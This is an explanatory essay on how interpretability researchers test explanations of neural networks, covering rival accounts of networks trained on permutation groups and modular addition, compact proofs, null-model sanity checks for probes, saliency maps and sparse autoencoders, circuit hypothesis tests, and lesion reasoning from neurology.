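The left number is the same for every a that brings the same card to place 1. The permutations that bring a given card there form a set called a coset. In general, a coset is the result of multiplying every member of a subgroup, which is a smaller group inside the larger one, by the same permutation. In S3, the two permutations that leave the card in place 3 alone form a subgroup, and its left cosets sort all six permutations by where they send that card.

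Stander and colleagues measured how closely a neuron's left or right numbers follow the cosets of a subgroup H:

C = (sum of the variances within each coset of H) / (variance over all permutations)

C is zero if the numbers are constant within every coset. The team trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, and searched all 156 subgroups of S5 and all 1,455 of S6 for the one that fit each neuron best. More than 99.2 per cent of the neurons had a C below 1. That threshold is lenient, but the vast majority of those neurons had a C below one millionth. Removing the neurons with a C of 1 or more did not change the accuracy of 126 of the 128 S5 networks, and the other two fell to 99 and 98 per cent.

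The paper then argues explicitly that cosets explain the evidence better than matrices do. It goes through the findings of Chughtai and colleagues one at a time and checks whether the coset account would also have led us to expect them. Both accounts would lead us to expect the correlation between scores and traces, even though it sounds like direct evidence for matrices. In S3, the number of cards that a candidate answer c sends to the same place as ab does is 3 for the right answer, 1 for three of the wrong ones and 0 for the other two. Subtracting one from each count gives 2, 0 and −1, which are the traces of the triangle's matrices. A network that counts shared cosets therefore produces the same pattern of scores as one that computes traces. The coset account also fits the earlier ablations, because they damaged the same weights that it relies on.

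Stander and colleagues replied differently to the two remaining lines of evidence, the lookup of matrices and their multiplication. They found no evidence for either, except in the case of the sign representation. They did find that the weights concentrate on particular representations, but they regarded this as a by-product of the cosets. Failing to find a rival's evidence is a weaker argument than explaining it, and the failure may reflect a disagreement about what would count as a lookup table.

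They then listed findings that the matrix account gave no reason to expect. The main one was the concentration on cosets itself. Another was that output weights correlated at 81.4 per cent on average for neurons concentrated on the same coset, but at −0.2 per cent for neurons that shared only a related type of subgroup. They concluded that the coset account explains all the evidence for the matrix account and more, which is premise 3 of the inference applied to one named rival.

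The team also tested the coset account by intervening on the 128 S5 networks. If the left and right numbers have to cancel, reversing the signs of both should not hurt performance, but reversing only one should ruin it. If much of the information lies in sums that are exactly zero, noise that pushes sums up should do more damage than noise that pushes them down, because ReLU removes small negative values. Because ReLU hides negative sums, replacing it with the absolute value, which turns −4 into 4, should make each neuron a better detector. With this replacement, the loss fell from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. Stander and colleagues called this a very strange property that the matrix account does not predict.

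### Interventions that both accounts could survive

All these predictions came true, but that supports the coset account only if other mechanisms would have given different results. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) checked whether they would by repeating the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 53. A clock face works the same way with 12, so 9 + 5 = 2. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except the whole group and zero alone, so it has no cosets of the kind the account requires. Each cell below gives average accuracy and loss over 128 runs.

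| Change to the network | Permutations of five things (Stander and colleagues) | Addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99%, 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55%, 0.0711 |
| Swap left and right embeddings | 1%, 4.76 | 3.85%, 4.15 |
| Reverse both signs | 100%, 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69%, 0.0663 |
| Reverse left sign only | 0%, 22.39 | 0%, 17.2 |
| Reverse right sign only | 0%, 22.36 | 0%, 17.2 |
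| Absolute value for ReLU | 100%, 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88%, 0.0045 |
| Noise averaging +1 | 88%, 0.029 | 49.80%, 1.79 |
| Noise averaging −1 | 98%, 0.0021 | 83.17%, 0.780 |

The effect sizes differ, partly because the addition networks had less training, but every intervention has the same kind of effect in both columns. So these results can't distinguish the coset account from its rivals.

Wu and colleagues also have a more ordinary explanation for the absolute-value result. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|. In these networks the plain x terms cancel when the neurons' contributions are summed, leaving only the |x| terms. Using |x| throughout therefore roughly doubles every neuron's contribution. A network that already gives the right answers then assigns them higher probability, which lowers its loss. A collapse in accuracy would have been strong evidence against the coset account,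 but the experiment's success is much weaker evidence for it.

### The structure that both teams had missed

The triangle also helps explain what Wu and colleagues found in the S5 networks. If an arrow runs from its centre to each corner, each of the six matrices only rearranges these three arrows among themselves. The team calls a set of arrows with this property a ρ-set. How far each arrow reaches along a line through the centre depends on the line's direction. If the line is parallel to one side of the triangle, and one direction along it counts as negative, the three distances are in the proportion 2, 0 and −2, which are the numbers in the coset neuron above.

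Each neuron in the new account belongs to a pair of arrows, p and q. The same line, with direction d, serves all the neurons in a circuit, and there is a neuron for every possible pair. The circuit's contribution to the score of an answer c is:

−sum over all pairs p, q of (p · ρ(c)q) × ReLU(p · ρ(a)d − d · ρ(b)q)

The dot measures how closely two arrows point the same way. Because the matrices only shuffle the arrows, relabeling the pairs doesn't change the sum. After relabeling, the formula depends on a, b and c only through the combination a⁻¹cb⁻¹, where a⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes a. This combination leaves everything in place exactly when c = ab. The circuit's scores therefore depend only on how a candidate answer differs from the right one, so the circuit works the same way for all 14,400 multiplications.

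This formula explains what the neurons do, which the matrix account did not. The coset account did not explain why the networks use 2, 0 and −2, since any three distinct numbers, such as 5, 1 and 0, would cancel in the right places. The reaches of the triangle's three arrows along a line always add up to zero, so each neuron's numbers belong to a single representation. A set like 5, 1 and 0 would also contain a constant part, which belongs to a different representation.

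The arrows also resolve the puzzle about the two representations with 4-by-4 matrices. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has 5 arrows, so a full circuit needs 25 neurons. The smallest for the sign-standard representation has 10, so a full circuit needs 100. Wu and colleagues found that the representations rank in popularity by the size of their smallest ρ-set. Chughtai and colleagues had expected the size of the matrices to matter. The representation with 6-by-6 matrices, which none of the 50 earlier runs had learned, would need 400 neurons, but the networks have only 128.

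In all the networks that Wu and colleagues examined, the neurons had both of the properties reported earlier. They used the entries of a single representation and were constant on cosets. The team proved that a set of left or right numbers has both properties exactly when it comes from a ρ-set. So the two sets of observations were compatible, and only the explanations of how the neurons work together were rivals. Harman's unsolved question of when hypotheses compete mattered in practice here, because treating the observations as competitors made it harder to see that they belonged together.

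### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

An explanation that improves on two incomplete ones may still be incomplete, as van Fraassen's objection implies. Wu and colleagues therefore wanted a test that doesn't depend on which rivals are being compared. They used compact proofs, a method that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues had introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

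Anyone can establish the accuracy of such a small network without understanding it, by running it on every input. But someone who understands the network should be able to take shortcuts, such as checking one case and using a symmetry to cover the rest. A compact proof comes from a program that takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation, and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can only lower it. An explanation is better the closer the guarantee comes to the true accuracy and the more time it saves.

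For the permutation networks, the program works as follows:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealized network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate a margin by which the idealized network is sure to prefer the right answer.
3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can depart from the idealized ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the limit.

If the idealized network scores the right answer at least 10 points above any other, and the real network's departures from it can shrink that margin by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer. With ρ-sets, step 2 takes a single run of the idealized network, because the margin is the same for every input. The program takes time proportional to the square of the group's size, compared with the cube for brute force.

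Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and obtained these averages:

| Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| ρ-set account, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| ρ-set account, where its conditions hold | 91.7% | |

The guarantee averaged 50.4 per cent, but it was close to 100 per cent for roughly half the networks and 0 for the rest. The conditions of the account failed in 45 of the networks. In some of these the neurons didn't share a single line, and in others some pairs of arrows had no neuron. The other 55 networks averaged 91.7 per cent, which brings the average across all 100 to 50.4. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained.

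A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, because it requires the network's actual weights, not just its behaviour, to be close to what the explanation specifies. The 0 per cent for cosets is harder to interpret. To get a guarantee, the team had to turn an informal account into a program, and they assumed the worst case wherever the account was not specific. They acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been too harsh, and that a poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation. The 0 per cent does show that the coset account, as they formalized it, was too incomplete to guarantee a single correct answer, although Stander's team had described the networks as completely reverse engineered.

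The time saved is also smaller than it looks, because the 0.75 seconds exclude the time spent finding the arrows for each network. The team's automatic procedure for finding them was fragile, so they ran it several times per network and kept the best result. On a network this small, the guarantee is useful only as a way to score an explanation without comparing it with another, which is one way to make Lipton's "good enough" precise.

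### Rivals for modular addition

A similar dispute arose over networks that do modular addition, and it has moved on since 2025. Nanda, Chan and colleagues had reported in 2023 that such networks place numbers around a circle and add their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), called this algorithm the Clock and argued that some networks use a different one, the Pizza. With θ for the angle of the first number and φ for that of the second, the two algorithms produce different points from the same inputs:

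Clock: (cos(θ + φ), sin(θ + φ))

Pizza: (cos θ + cos φ, sin θ + sin φ)

The Clock's points all lie on the circle. The Pizza adds two arrows, and their sum is long when the numbers are close together on the circle and zero when they are opposite each other, so the Pizza's points fill a disc. Which algorithm a network learned seemed to depend on whether its attention was fixed or learned in training.

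Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded two networks that Zhong's team had published, one described as a Clock and the other as a Pizza. In both, the inputs to a group of related neurons formed the same disc, with more than 99 per cent of the variance in two dimensions. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the difference between the two designs was detectable but very small. The team also proved that if every neuron adds one wave for each input number, and certain symmetry conditions hold, the only possible shapes are the Pizza's disc and a torus, the surface of a ring, which earlier work had not identified. A simpler design that keeps the two numbers separate at the start did produce the torus. The Clock is possible in theory, but they conclude that it doesn't arise naturally in practice. Their evidence concerns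 the first layer of neurons, and circles do appear in later layers.

The same group had already proposed a common description of the earlier accounts in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from the fact that remainders can identify a number. For example, a number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. Each remainder corresponds to a coset, and the answer is the number the cosets have in common. A prime modulus such as 53 has no such cosets, so the team introduced approximate ones, sets of numbers that lie close together on a circle reordered to suit a given neuron.

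Loosening a definition makes an account easier to fit to any network, so it matters that this one also predicts how many different wave frequencies a network needs. That number should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found that logarithmic curves fitted the counts very well, for both prime and composite moduli. Researchers still disagree about the outcome of the original dispute. McCracken and colleagues describe the coset result of Stander and colleagues as a refutation of the general claim about matrices, while Wu and colleagues treat both accounts as partly right.

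In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived part of the disputed structure from the training process. They analysed a simplified network that squares its sums, where the others apply ReLU, and that trains on every pair in the group. They proved that, in an approximation that holds while the outputs are small, each neuron almost surely settles on a single representation (together with its mirror image, if that is different). Its left, right and output weights also line up in a fixed way. Chughtai and colleagues had already observed the single representation, and the alignment matches a relation that Wu and colleagues had found in trained networks.

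The theorem supports what these accounts have in common, but it doesn't cover finite sets of arrows, so it doesn't explain the cosets. It also covers only how the neurons develop. The proof that such networks reach perfect accuracy applies only to groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter, which excludes permutations of three or more things. In experiments with very wide networks, He and colleagues found that representations with larger matrices were more common. The explanation based on the number of neurons may therefore hold only when neurons are scarce.

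### Where the new rivals came from

The matrix account began with a conversation at a party, according to the acknowledgements of Chughtai and colleagues. Sam Marks and Joe Benton saw a connection between multiplying permutations and the mathematics of representations, and Marks contributed the core idea of the algorithm. The team already knew how networks could do modular addition with sines and cosines, which is a special case of the new algorithm. Generalising from a known case is a productive way to find a hypothesis, but it steers attention towards what the known and new cases share. Addition modulo a prime has no useful subgroups, so generalising from it could not have led the team to cosets.

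Stander and colleagues first noticed the same representations as their predecessors. Their own idea came later, from a histogram of one neuron's left and right numbers before ReLU removed the negative ones. The values fell into a few narrow clusters, which matched the cosets of a subgroup with 20 members. The team searched every subgroup for each neuron only after seeing this match. Anyone could have drawn the histogram a year earlier, but the matrix account gave no reason to do so.

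Wu and colleagues started from a detail that the matrix account had left open, which was the combination of matrix entries each neuron uses. They guessed one relation among the weights by analogy with work on modular addition, checked it, and looked for structure in what remained unexplained. After reducing each neuron to a few arrows, they found that the arrows fell into tight clusters, and team member Jacob Drori predicted that these would form a ρ-set. In the work on modular addition, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues credit their result to studying all the neurons of one frequency together, whereas others had interpreted neurons and weights individually.

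Each of these teams found its hypothesis by looking at a quantity that the existing account had given nobody a reason to examine, not by listing the possibilities in advance, as Platt's procedure requires. The compact proofs helped in a different way, because a failed guarantee can reveal that an explanation is missing before anyone has thought of it. Wu and colleagues learned that they had misunderstood some of their networks when they tried and failed to prove good guarantees. For those that lack some pairs of arrows, they suspect that the remaining neurons approximate the full sum, much as a few sample points can approximate the area under a curve. This guess has not yet led to a guarantee.

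## Testing whether the method would find a mechanism where there is none

Whether an account describes a network in terms of matrices, cosets or arrows, it has a more general rival. The method of analysis may have produced the result, and would have produced something similar for a network with no such mechanism. This rival belongs on every list of hypotheses. A researcher can test it without knowing the true mechanism by running the same analysis on a null model, a comparison system known to lack the proposed mechanism.

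### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after the study, recounts that a standard analysis of the time identified parts of the salmon's brain as significantly related to the emotional situations.

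The error came from the number of tests. Such an analysis divides the scan into thousands of small volumes, called voxels, and tests each one separately. If there are 10,000 voxels and the analysis accepts any result that chance would produce once in a thousand tests, pure noise will yield about ten accepted voxels. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. A threshold of 0.05 / 10,000 = 0.000005 per voxel keeps the chance of one or more false alarms in the whole scan below 5 per cent.

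In the same year Edward Vul and colleagues criticized a related practice that exaggerates effect sizes. Researchers would search for voxels whose activity correlated with some trait across people, then report the correlation in those voxels from the same data. With 16 people and 10,000 voxels of noise, about a dozen voxels will correlate with the trait above 0.7 by chance. If the researchers keep only those voxels, the average correlation must also be above 0.7, but new scans would give an average near zero. Interpretability researchers run the same risk when they pick the attention heads with the largest effects on a set of prompts and then report the effects measured on those same prompts.

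*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the salmon result with BERT, an early language model. With random weights in place of the trained ones, the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Many patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the 5 per cent level before correcting for the number of tests. That correction should remove these weak correlations. But a probe trained on the same random network also classified new sentences as positive or negative better than chance, and the correction would not remove that result. A random network still produces different activations for different words, and words like "awful" help indicate whether a review is positive. So in neural networks, noise is often a smaller problem than real information that was already in the input.

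### Maps that survive the loss of the weights

Saliency methods are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network's classification. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers in 17 stages, working back from the output to the input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should change substantially as the weights are randomized.

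The simplest method, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the score, passed this test. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative contributions, produced almost the same map whatever the weights were. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image without using a trained network. The maps seemed convincing because people would expect a bird classifier to use the edges of the bird.

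Other methods gave mixed results. Some multiply each pixel by a measure of the network's sensitivity to it. Because the image is a factor in that product, the bird stayed visible in their maps after several stages of randomization, but the signs of the values were scrambled almost immediately. These methods therefore passed only when the comparison took account of the signs.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues objected to using this test to rank methods. They proved that maps made of random noise get nearly the best possible score, because random maps don't resemble each other. They also found that randomizing the upper layers changes less than one might expect. If the lower layers ignore part of an image, that part stays irrelevant whatever the upper layers do, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. When they blurred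 the regions each map marked as important and measured the effect on the classification, Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the randomization test, did better than several methods that had passed it.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test helps to explain why passing can mean so little. For Mayo, a result is good evidence for a hypothesis H only if it meets two conditions:

1. The result fits H.
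2. If H were false, the test would very probably have produced a result that fits H less well.

A test can be severe for one error and useless for another. Suppose we use the randomization test to check whether a saliency method reveals what a network learned. An edge detector would fail, so passing is good evidence that the method isn't just detecting edges. But noise passes almost every time, even though it reveals nothing about the network, so passing is no evidence that the method's maps aren't noise. The interventions on the permutation networks had the same weakness, since networks that could not contain the proposed cosets also passed.

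Mayo's second condition resembles premise 3 of inference to the best explanation, that no available rival explains the evidence as well. But it uses the frequency with which a rival would produce the same result instead of a judgement about explanations. A researcher with a null model of the rival can measure this frequency by counting how often the model produces that result.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

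Because researchers train a probe, it may learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the network. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, each word gets an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 2. The network has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorized them. The measure is

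selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that identifies parts of speech with 95 per cent accuracy and arbitrary labels with 90 per cent has a selectivity of only 5 points, the difference between the two. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes, which can only weight and add activations, were about as accurate on this task as probes with several layers, but more selective.

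Using a control task this way means assuming that a probe's accuracy on arbitrary labels comes from the probe alone. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.48 per cent on a control task, 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although another experiment there had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption because activations usually reveal which word the model is processing. An arbitrary label depends only on the word, so the network may supply most of the information the probe needs.

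Shuffling the labels across examples is an easier control to pass. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports that probes on 13 models sorted inputs into three classes with accuracies from 0.69 to 0.91. With shuffled labels, the average fell to 0.332, almost exactly chance. But shuffling leaves nothing to learn that would carry over to new examples, so nearly any properly tested probe would fall to chance. The result helps to exclude mistakes such as test examples leaking into the training data, but it doesn't exclude the possibility that the probe merely detects telltale words. To test for that, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a classifier that is given only short strings of characters from the text, not the model's activations.

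The most informative control is one built for a particular rival. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The study therefore shuffled the real labels only among activations at the same position. A probe that detects nothing but position would do equally well with real and shuffled labels. All 50 probes at the main layers did better with the real ones, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. (The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5.)

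### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. The best-known demonstration is by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion weights) and on copies with random weights. As a further control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each word's input with fresh noise every time the word occurred.

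Another language model then labelled a sample of 100 directions from each autoencoder. It read texts that strongly activated a direction, wrote a description, and used the description to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the direction. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for random and trained networks overlapped, and the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random networks scored lower than the trained one.

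Other researchers replied that the labelling procedure explains part of this result. Many directions in a random network respond to a single word. One example from Heap and colleagues responded strongly to "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches or running shoes. Such directions score well because "active on this word" is the easiest kind of label to write and check. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers had found many single-word directions in a random one-layer model, but could make little sense of the other directions.

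Data from Heap and colleagues support this reply. They measured how widely each direction's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased in later layers of the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained networks had directions that responded to varied words and still matched their labels well, a difference the average score does not show.

A random network also passes on structure from its input. Suppose an input x really is the kind of sum that a sparse autoencoder looks for. With D for the stock of directions and z for their strengths, most of which are zero,

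x = Dz

Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the strengths z are the same, so an autoencoder may still find the new directions. A direction for "trainers" can therefore be real and correctly labelled even though training played no part in producing it. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make data look sparser than it was, and they leave open which effect matters more. They point out that an earlier study found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones for chess, where a useful concept such as a fork is not a single item of the input.

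Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders have found what a model has learned, but they don't claim that autoencoders miss it.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. The partly randomized autoencoders scored about as well as normal ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well labels predicted activity, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with single directions, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

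Much of this closeness comes from a version whose directions had to stay near their random starting points, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. A direction can meet that restriction and still have a similarity of about 0.6 to a learned direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B, the main model used, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So this version has still learned something. When the directions were random and completely fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

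In concept detection, however, completely fixed directions reached 0.70 at one setting, the same as a normal autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of directions, some will match any given concept by chance, the same problem as in the salmon study.

They also ran the opposite check, on artificial data that did contain the structure in question. They built the data from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, although they reproduced about 71 per cent of the data's variance. Good reconstruction was therefore weak evidence that a design had found the right directions.

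### Ranking the real result among random ones

Random networks differ from one another, so a comparison with a single one may mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a test that uses many:

1. Run the analysis on the real network and record a score, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Make B randomized networks and run the whole analysis again on each.
3. Count how many of them score at least as high as the real network.
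4. Calculate p = (1 + that count) / (B + 1).

With B = 20 random networks, there are 21 networks including the real one. If the real network were another random one, each would be equally likely to rank first, so the real one would have a probability of 1/21, or about 0.048, of ranking first. That is the smallest p-value the test can give, and it is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one random network matches the real one, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result is no longer significant. With B = 100, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

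As in the salmon study, researchers who run many tests need to correct for multiple comparisons. A researcher who tests all 12 layers of BERT and divides the 0.05 threshold by 12 needs a p-value of at most 1/240 to call any one layer significant. Getting a p-value that low takes at least 239 random networks.

The paper applies the test to three probing tasks with B = 100. The first probe judged whether film reviews were positive. It did far better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish it from probes on random networks at any layer. The probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that BERT learned about sentiment. BERT may still have done so, and its advantage over the random networks did grow in later layers. The second probe identified parts of speech, and it beat the probes on random networks only in the middle layers.

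The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. For this probe, the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words as they enter the model. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variance in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained layers did better than the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations by the end of the network. This supports the claim that the later layers add geographical information. It is not evidence against the embeddings having learned some too, because the random networks used the same embeddings.

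### Choosing a null model

The result of the test depends on what the researcher randomizes. The paper lists several options, and each is suited to excluding a different rival:

| Null model | What it keeps | Rival it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The network's design and the input | Design and input alone produce the result |
| One block with new random weights | Everything learned elsewhere | The result does not depend on what this block learned |
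| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | Any other set of axes would give the same result |
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | The procedure scores well with nothing to find |

Rotating the activations can test a claim that one particular neuron tracks sentiment. The rotation mixes all the neurons together, so if single coordinates track sentiment just as well afterwards, the original neuron was not special. This test is useless for an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can adjust its weights to undo the rotation. Its score will hardly change after the rotation, whether or not the network learned anything.

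Null models can differ from each other even when they all have random weights. Heap and colleagues used untrained Pythia models and also trained ones whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. The models with replaced weights resembled the trained models more closely, perhaps because weights grow during training. A difference between a trained network and its untrained version may therefore reflect the size of the weights rather than what they encode.

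The obvious first test is to run the method on a network whose weights are all random. This applies even to causal methods, some of which can match an algorithm to a random network. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls eliminating such artifacts a low bar. A better score on the trained network than on random ones shows that training affected the score, but many mechanisms other than the proposed one could also explain the difference.

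### Random circuits

For circuits, the comparison can take place inside the trained network. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested six published circuits, including the ones for identifying indirect objects and continuing repeated sequences. Two came from networks that programmers had built to follow a specific procedure, so the correct circuit was known in advance.

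Three strict tests compared each circuit with an ideal:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the whole model should each do better than the other on about half the examples.
- **Independence:** with the circuit removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to that of the whole model.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to it.

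The two built circuits passed all three tests. The circuit for repeated sequences passed independence and minality, and one that completes code documentation passed only minimality. The indirect-object circuit failed all three, as did one that picks a later year to complete a phrase like "from the year 1973 to the year 19". Removing about 20 per cent of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, or about half of those in the circuit for years, reduced faithfulness only slightly.

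The failures are more informative than the passes. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the data give no strong evidence against it, so with too few examples even a bad circuit might pass. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, so it is unclear how severe these two tests are. The built circuits passed, which shows that a correct circuit can pass and makes it harder to blame the failures on an impossible standard.

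A more lenient test compared each circuit with 100 random ones from the same model. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. Luck is therefore a poor explanation of its performance, even though it failed every strict test.

When the team replaced activations with ones from a similar sentence, removing the indirect-object circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. The effect disappeared when they replaced the activations with zeros, so it came at least partly from the method of removal. The comparison with random circuits also leaves out the strongest alternatives. A different circuit that another team had carefully selected for the same task might be just as faithful, and 100 random draws are very unlikely to include it.

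## What damage to a part shows about where a function is located

Shi and colleagues removed circuits from a model and measured how much worse it performed. Neurologists have reasoned from damage in much the same way since the nineteenth century, and they know a good deal about how the reasoning fails. In its usual form, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Damage to part P impairs function F.
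2. Other functions survive the damage.
3. So P performs F.

Damaging a part can remove one function and leave the others intact even when the part doesn't perform that function. Cutting a lamp's cord, for example, puts out the light and leaves the rest of the house as it was, but the cord doesn't produce light. Concluding from such damage that the part performs the lost function is therefore an inference to the best explanation, and its strength depends on whether researchers can rule out other explanations for the same pattern of loss.

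### Broca's patients and the reach of a lesion

In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined a dying man named Leborgne, who for about two decades had answered nearly every question with the syllable "tan". Leborgne still seemed to understand much of what he heard. After his death, Broca found a large area of damage (a lesion) in the left frontal lobe. Leborgne had lost his speech years before his right arm became paralysed, so Broca attributed the speech loss to the part of the lesion where he reasoned the damage had started. This was the part that looked oldest, in the third fold of the frontal lobe. A second patient, Lelong, who could say only a handful of words, had a smaller lesion in much the same place. Neurologists later named this region Broca's area.

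Broca kept both brains whole, so he saw only their surfaces. In 2007 Nina Dronkers and colleagues scanned them with MRI and found that both lesions extended below the surface into a bundle of fibres connecting the front of the brain with the back. The patients may therefore have lost their speech partly because the damage disconnected regions that were still intact. Jay Mohr and colleagues had reported in 1978 that strokes confined to Broca's area usually cause speech problems that soon improve, not a lasting loss like Leborgne's. Broca's area does contribute to speech, but damage to it alone doesn't explain well why his two patients lost theirs.

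Damage can also impair regions that it never touches. The neurologist Constantin von Monakow named this effect diaschisis in 1914 and proposed that an intact region may stop working normally when it loses its input from a damaged one. Brain scans later showed that after a stroke on one side of the cerebrum, blood flow and energy use often fall on the opposite side of the cerebellum, which the stroke did not damage. A function that disappears after a lesion may therefore belong to a region some distance away. If the function returns, the distant region may have recovered, or another region may have taken over.

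The American psychologist Karl Lashley drew nearly the opposite conclusion from lesions. In the 1920s he removed different parts of the cortex from rats and tested the rats in mazes. The more cortex a rat had lost, the more errors it made, and the location of the loss made little difference. Lashley called this mass action and took it as evidence that maze learning has no particular location in the cortex.

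Walter Hunter offered a rival explanation in 1930. Rats can find their way through a maze by sight, touch, smell and the feel of their own movements. If each of these abilities has its own place in the cortex, a small lesion anywhere would remove one source of guidance and a large lesion would remove several, so errors would still depend mainly on the size of the lesion. Lashley's measurements therefore could not distinguish a function with no location from one made up of several localized parts.

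### Double dissociation

The second premise, that other functions survive, is meant to show that the damage was specific. But some functions may survive only because they are easier. If a patient can still read 90 per cent of common words but only 40 per cent of rare ones, general damage to reading would explain both figures.

Neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation, in which one patient loses function A but keeps B, and another loses B but keeps A. Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955. If A were just harder than B, no patient should lose B alone. Neuropsychologists usually conclude that A and B depend on separate parts, or modules.

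That conclusion also depends on the assumption that after damage to one part, the remaining parts keep working as they did before. If they do, whatever the patient can no longer do was the damaged part's job. Martha Farah called this the locality assumption and argued in 1994 that it is unsafe because parts of the brain interact too much.

Her best-known example concerns patients who have trouble recognizing living things but not tools or furniture. An obvious explanation is that the brain stores knowledge of living things separately. Farah and James McClelland had built a neural network in 1991 that instead divided knowledge into visual information (what things look like) and functional information (what they do or are for). They set the proportions by asking people to mark the visual and functional descriptions in dictionary definitions. Visual descriptions outnumbered functional ones by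 7.7 to 1 for living things and 1.4 to 1 for other things. Damage to the network's visual part impaired its knowledge of living things most, although no part of the network was reserved for them. It even impaired functional knowledge of living things, because the remaining functional information was too sparse to work properly without the visual information. Someone relying on the locality assumption would have wrongly inferred that the functional part was damaged too.

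In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), David Plaut showed that even a double dissociation need not reveal separate modules. His network, developed with Tim Shallice, read words aloud by way of their meanings. One set of connections led from a word's spelling to a rough version of its meaning, and another set, the clean-up connections, repaired errors in that version. Concrete words such as "bed" had more features of meaning than abstract words, so the network relied more on clean-up to get them right. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning impaired abstract words more, while severe damage to the clean-up connections impaired concrete words more.

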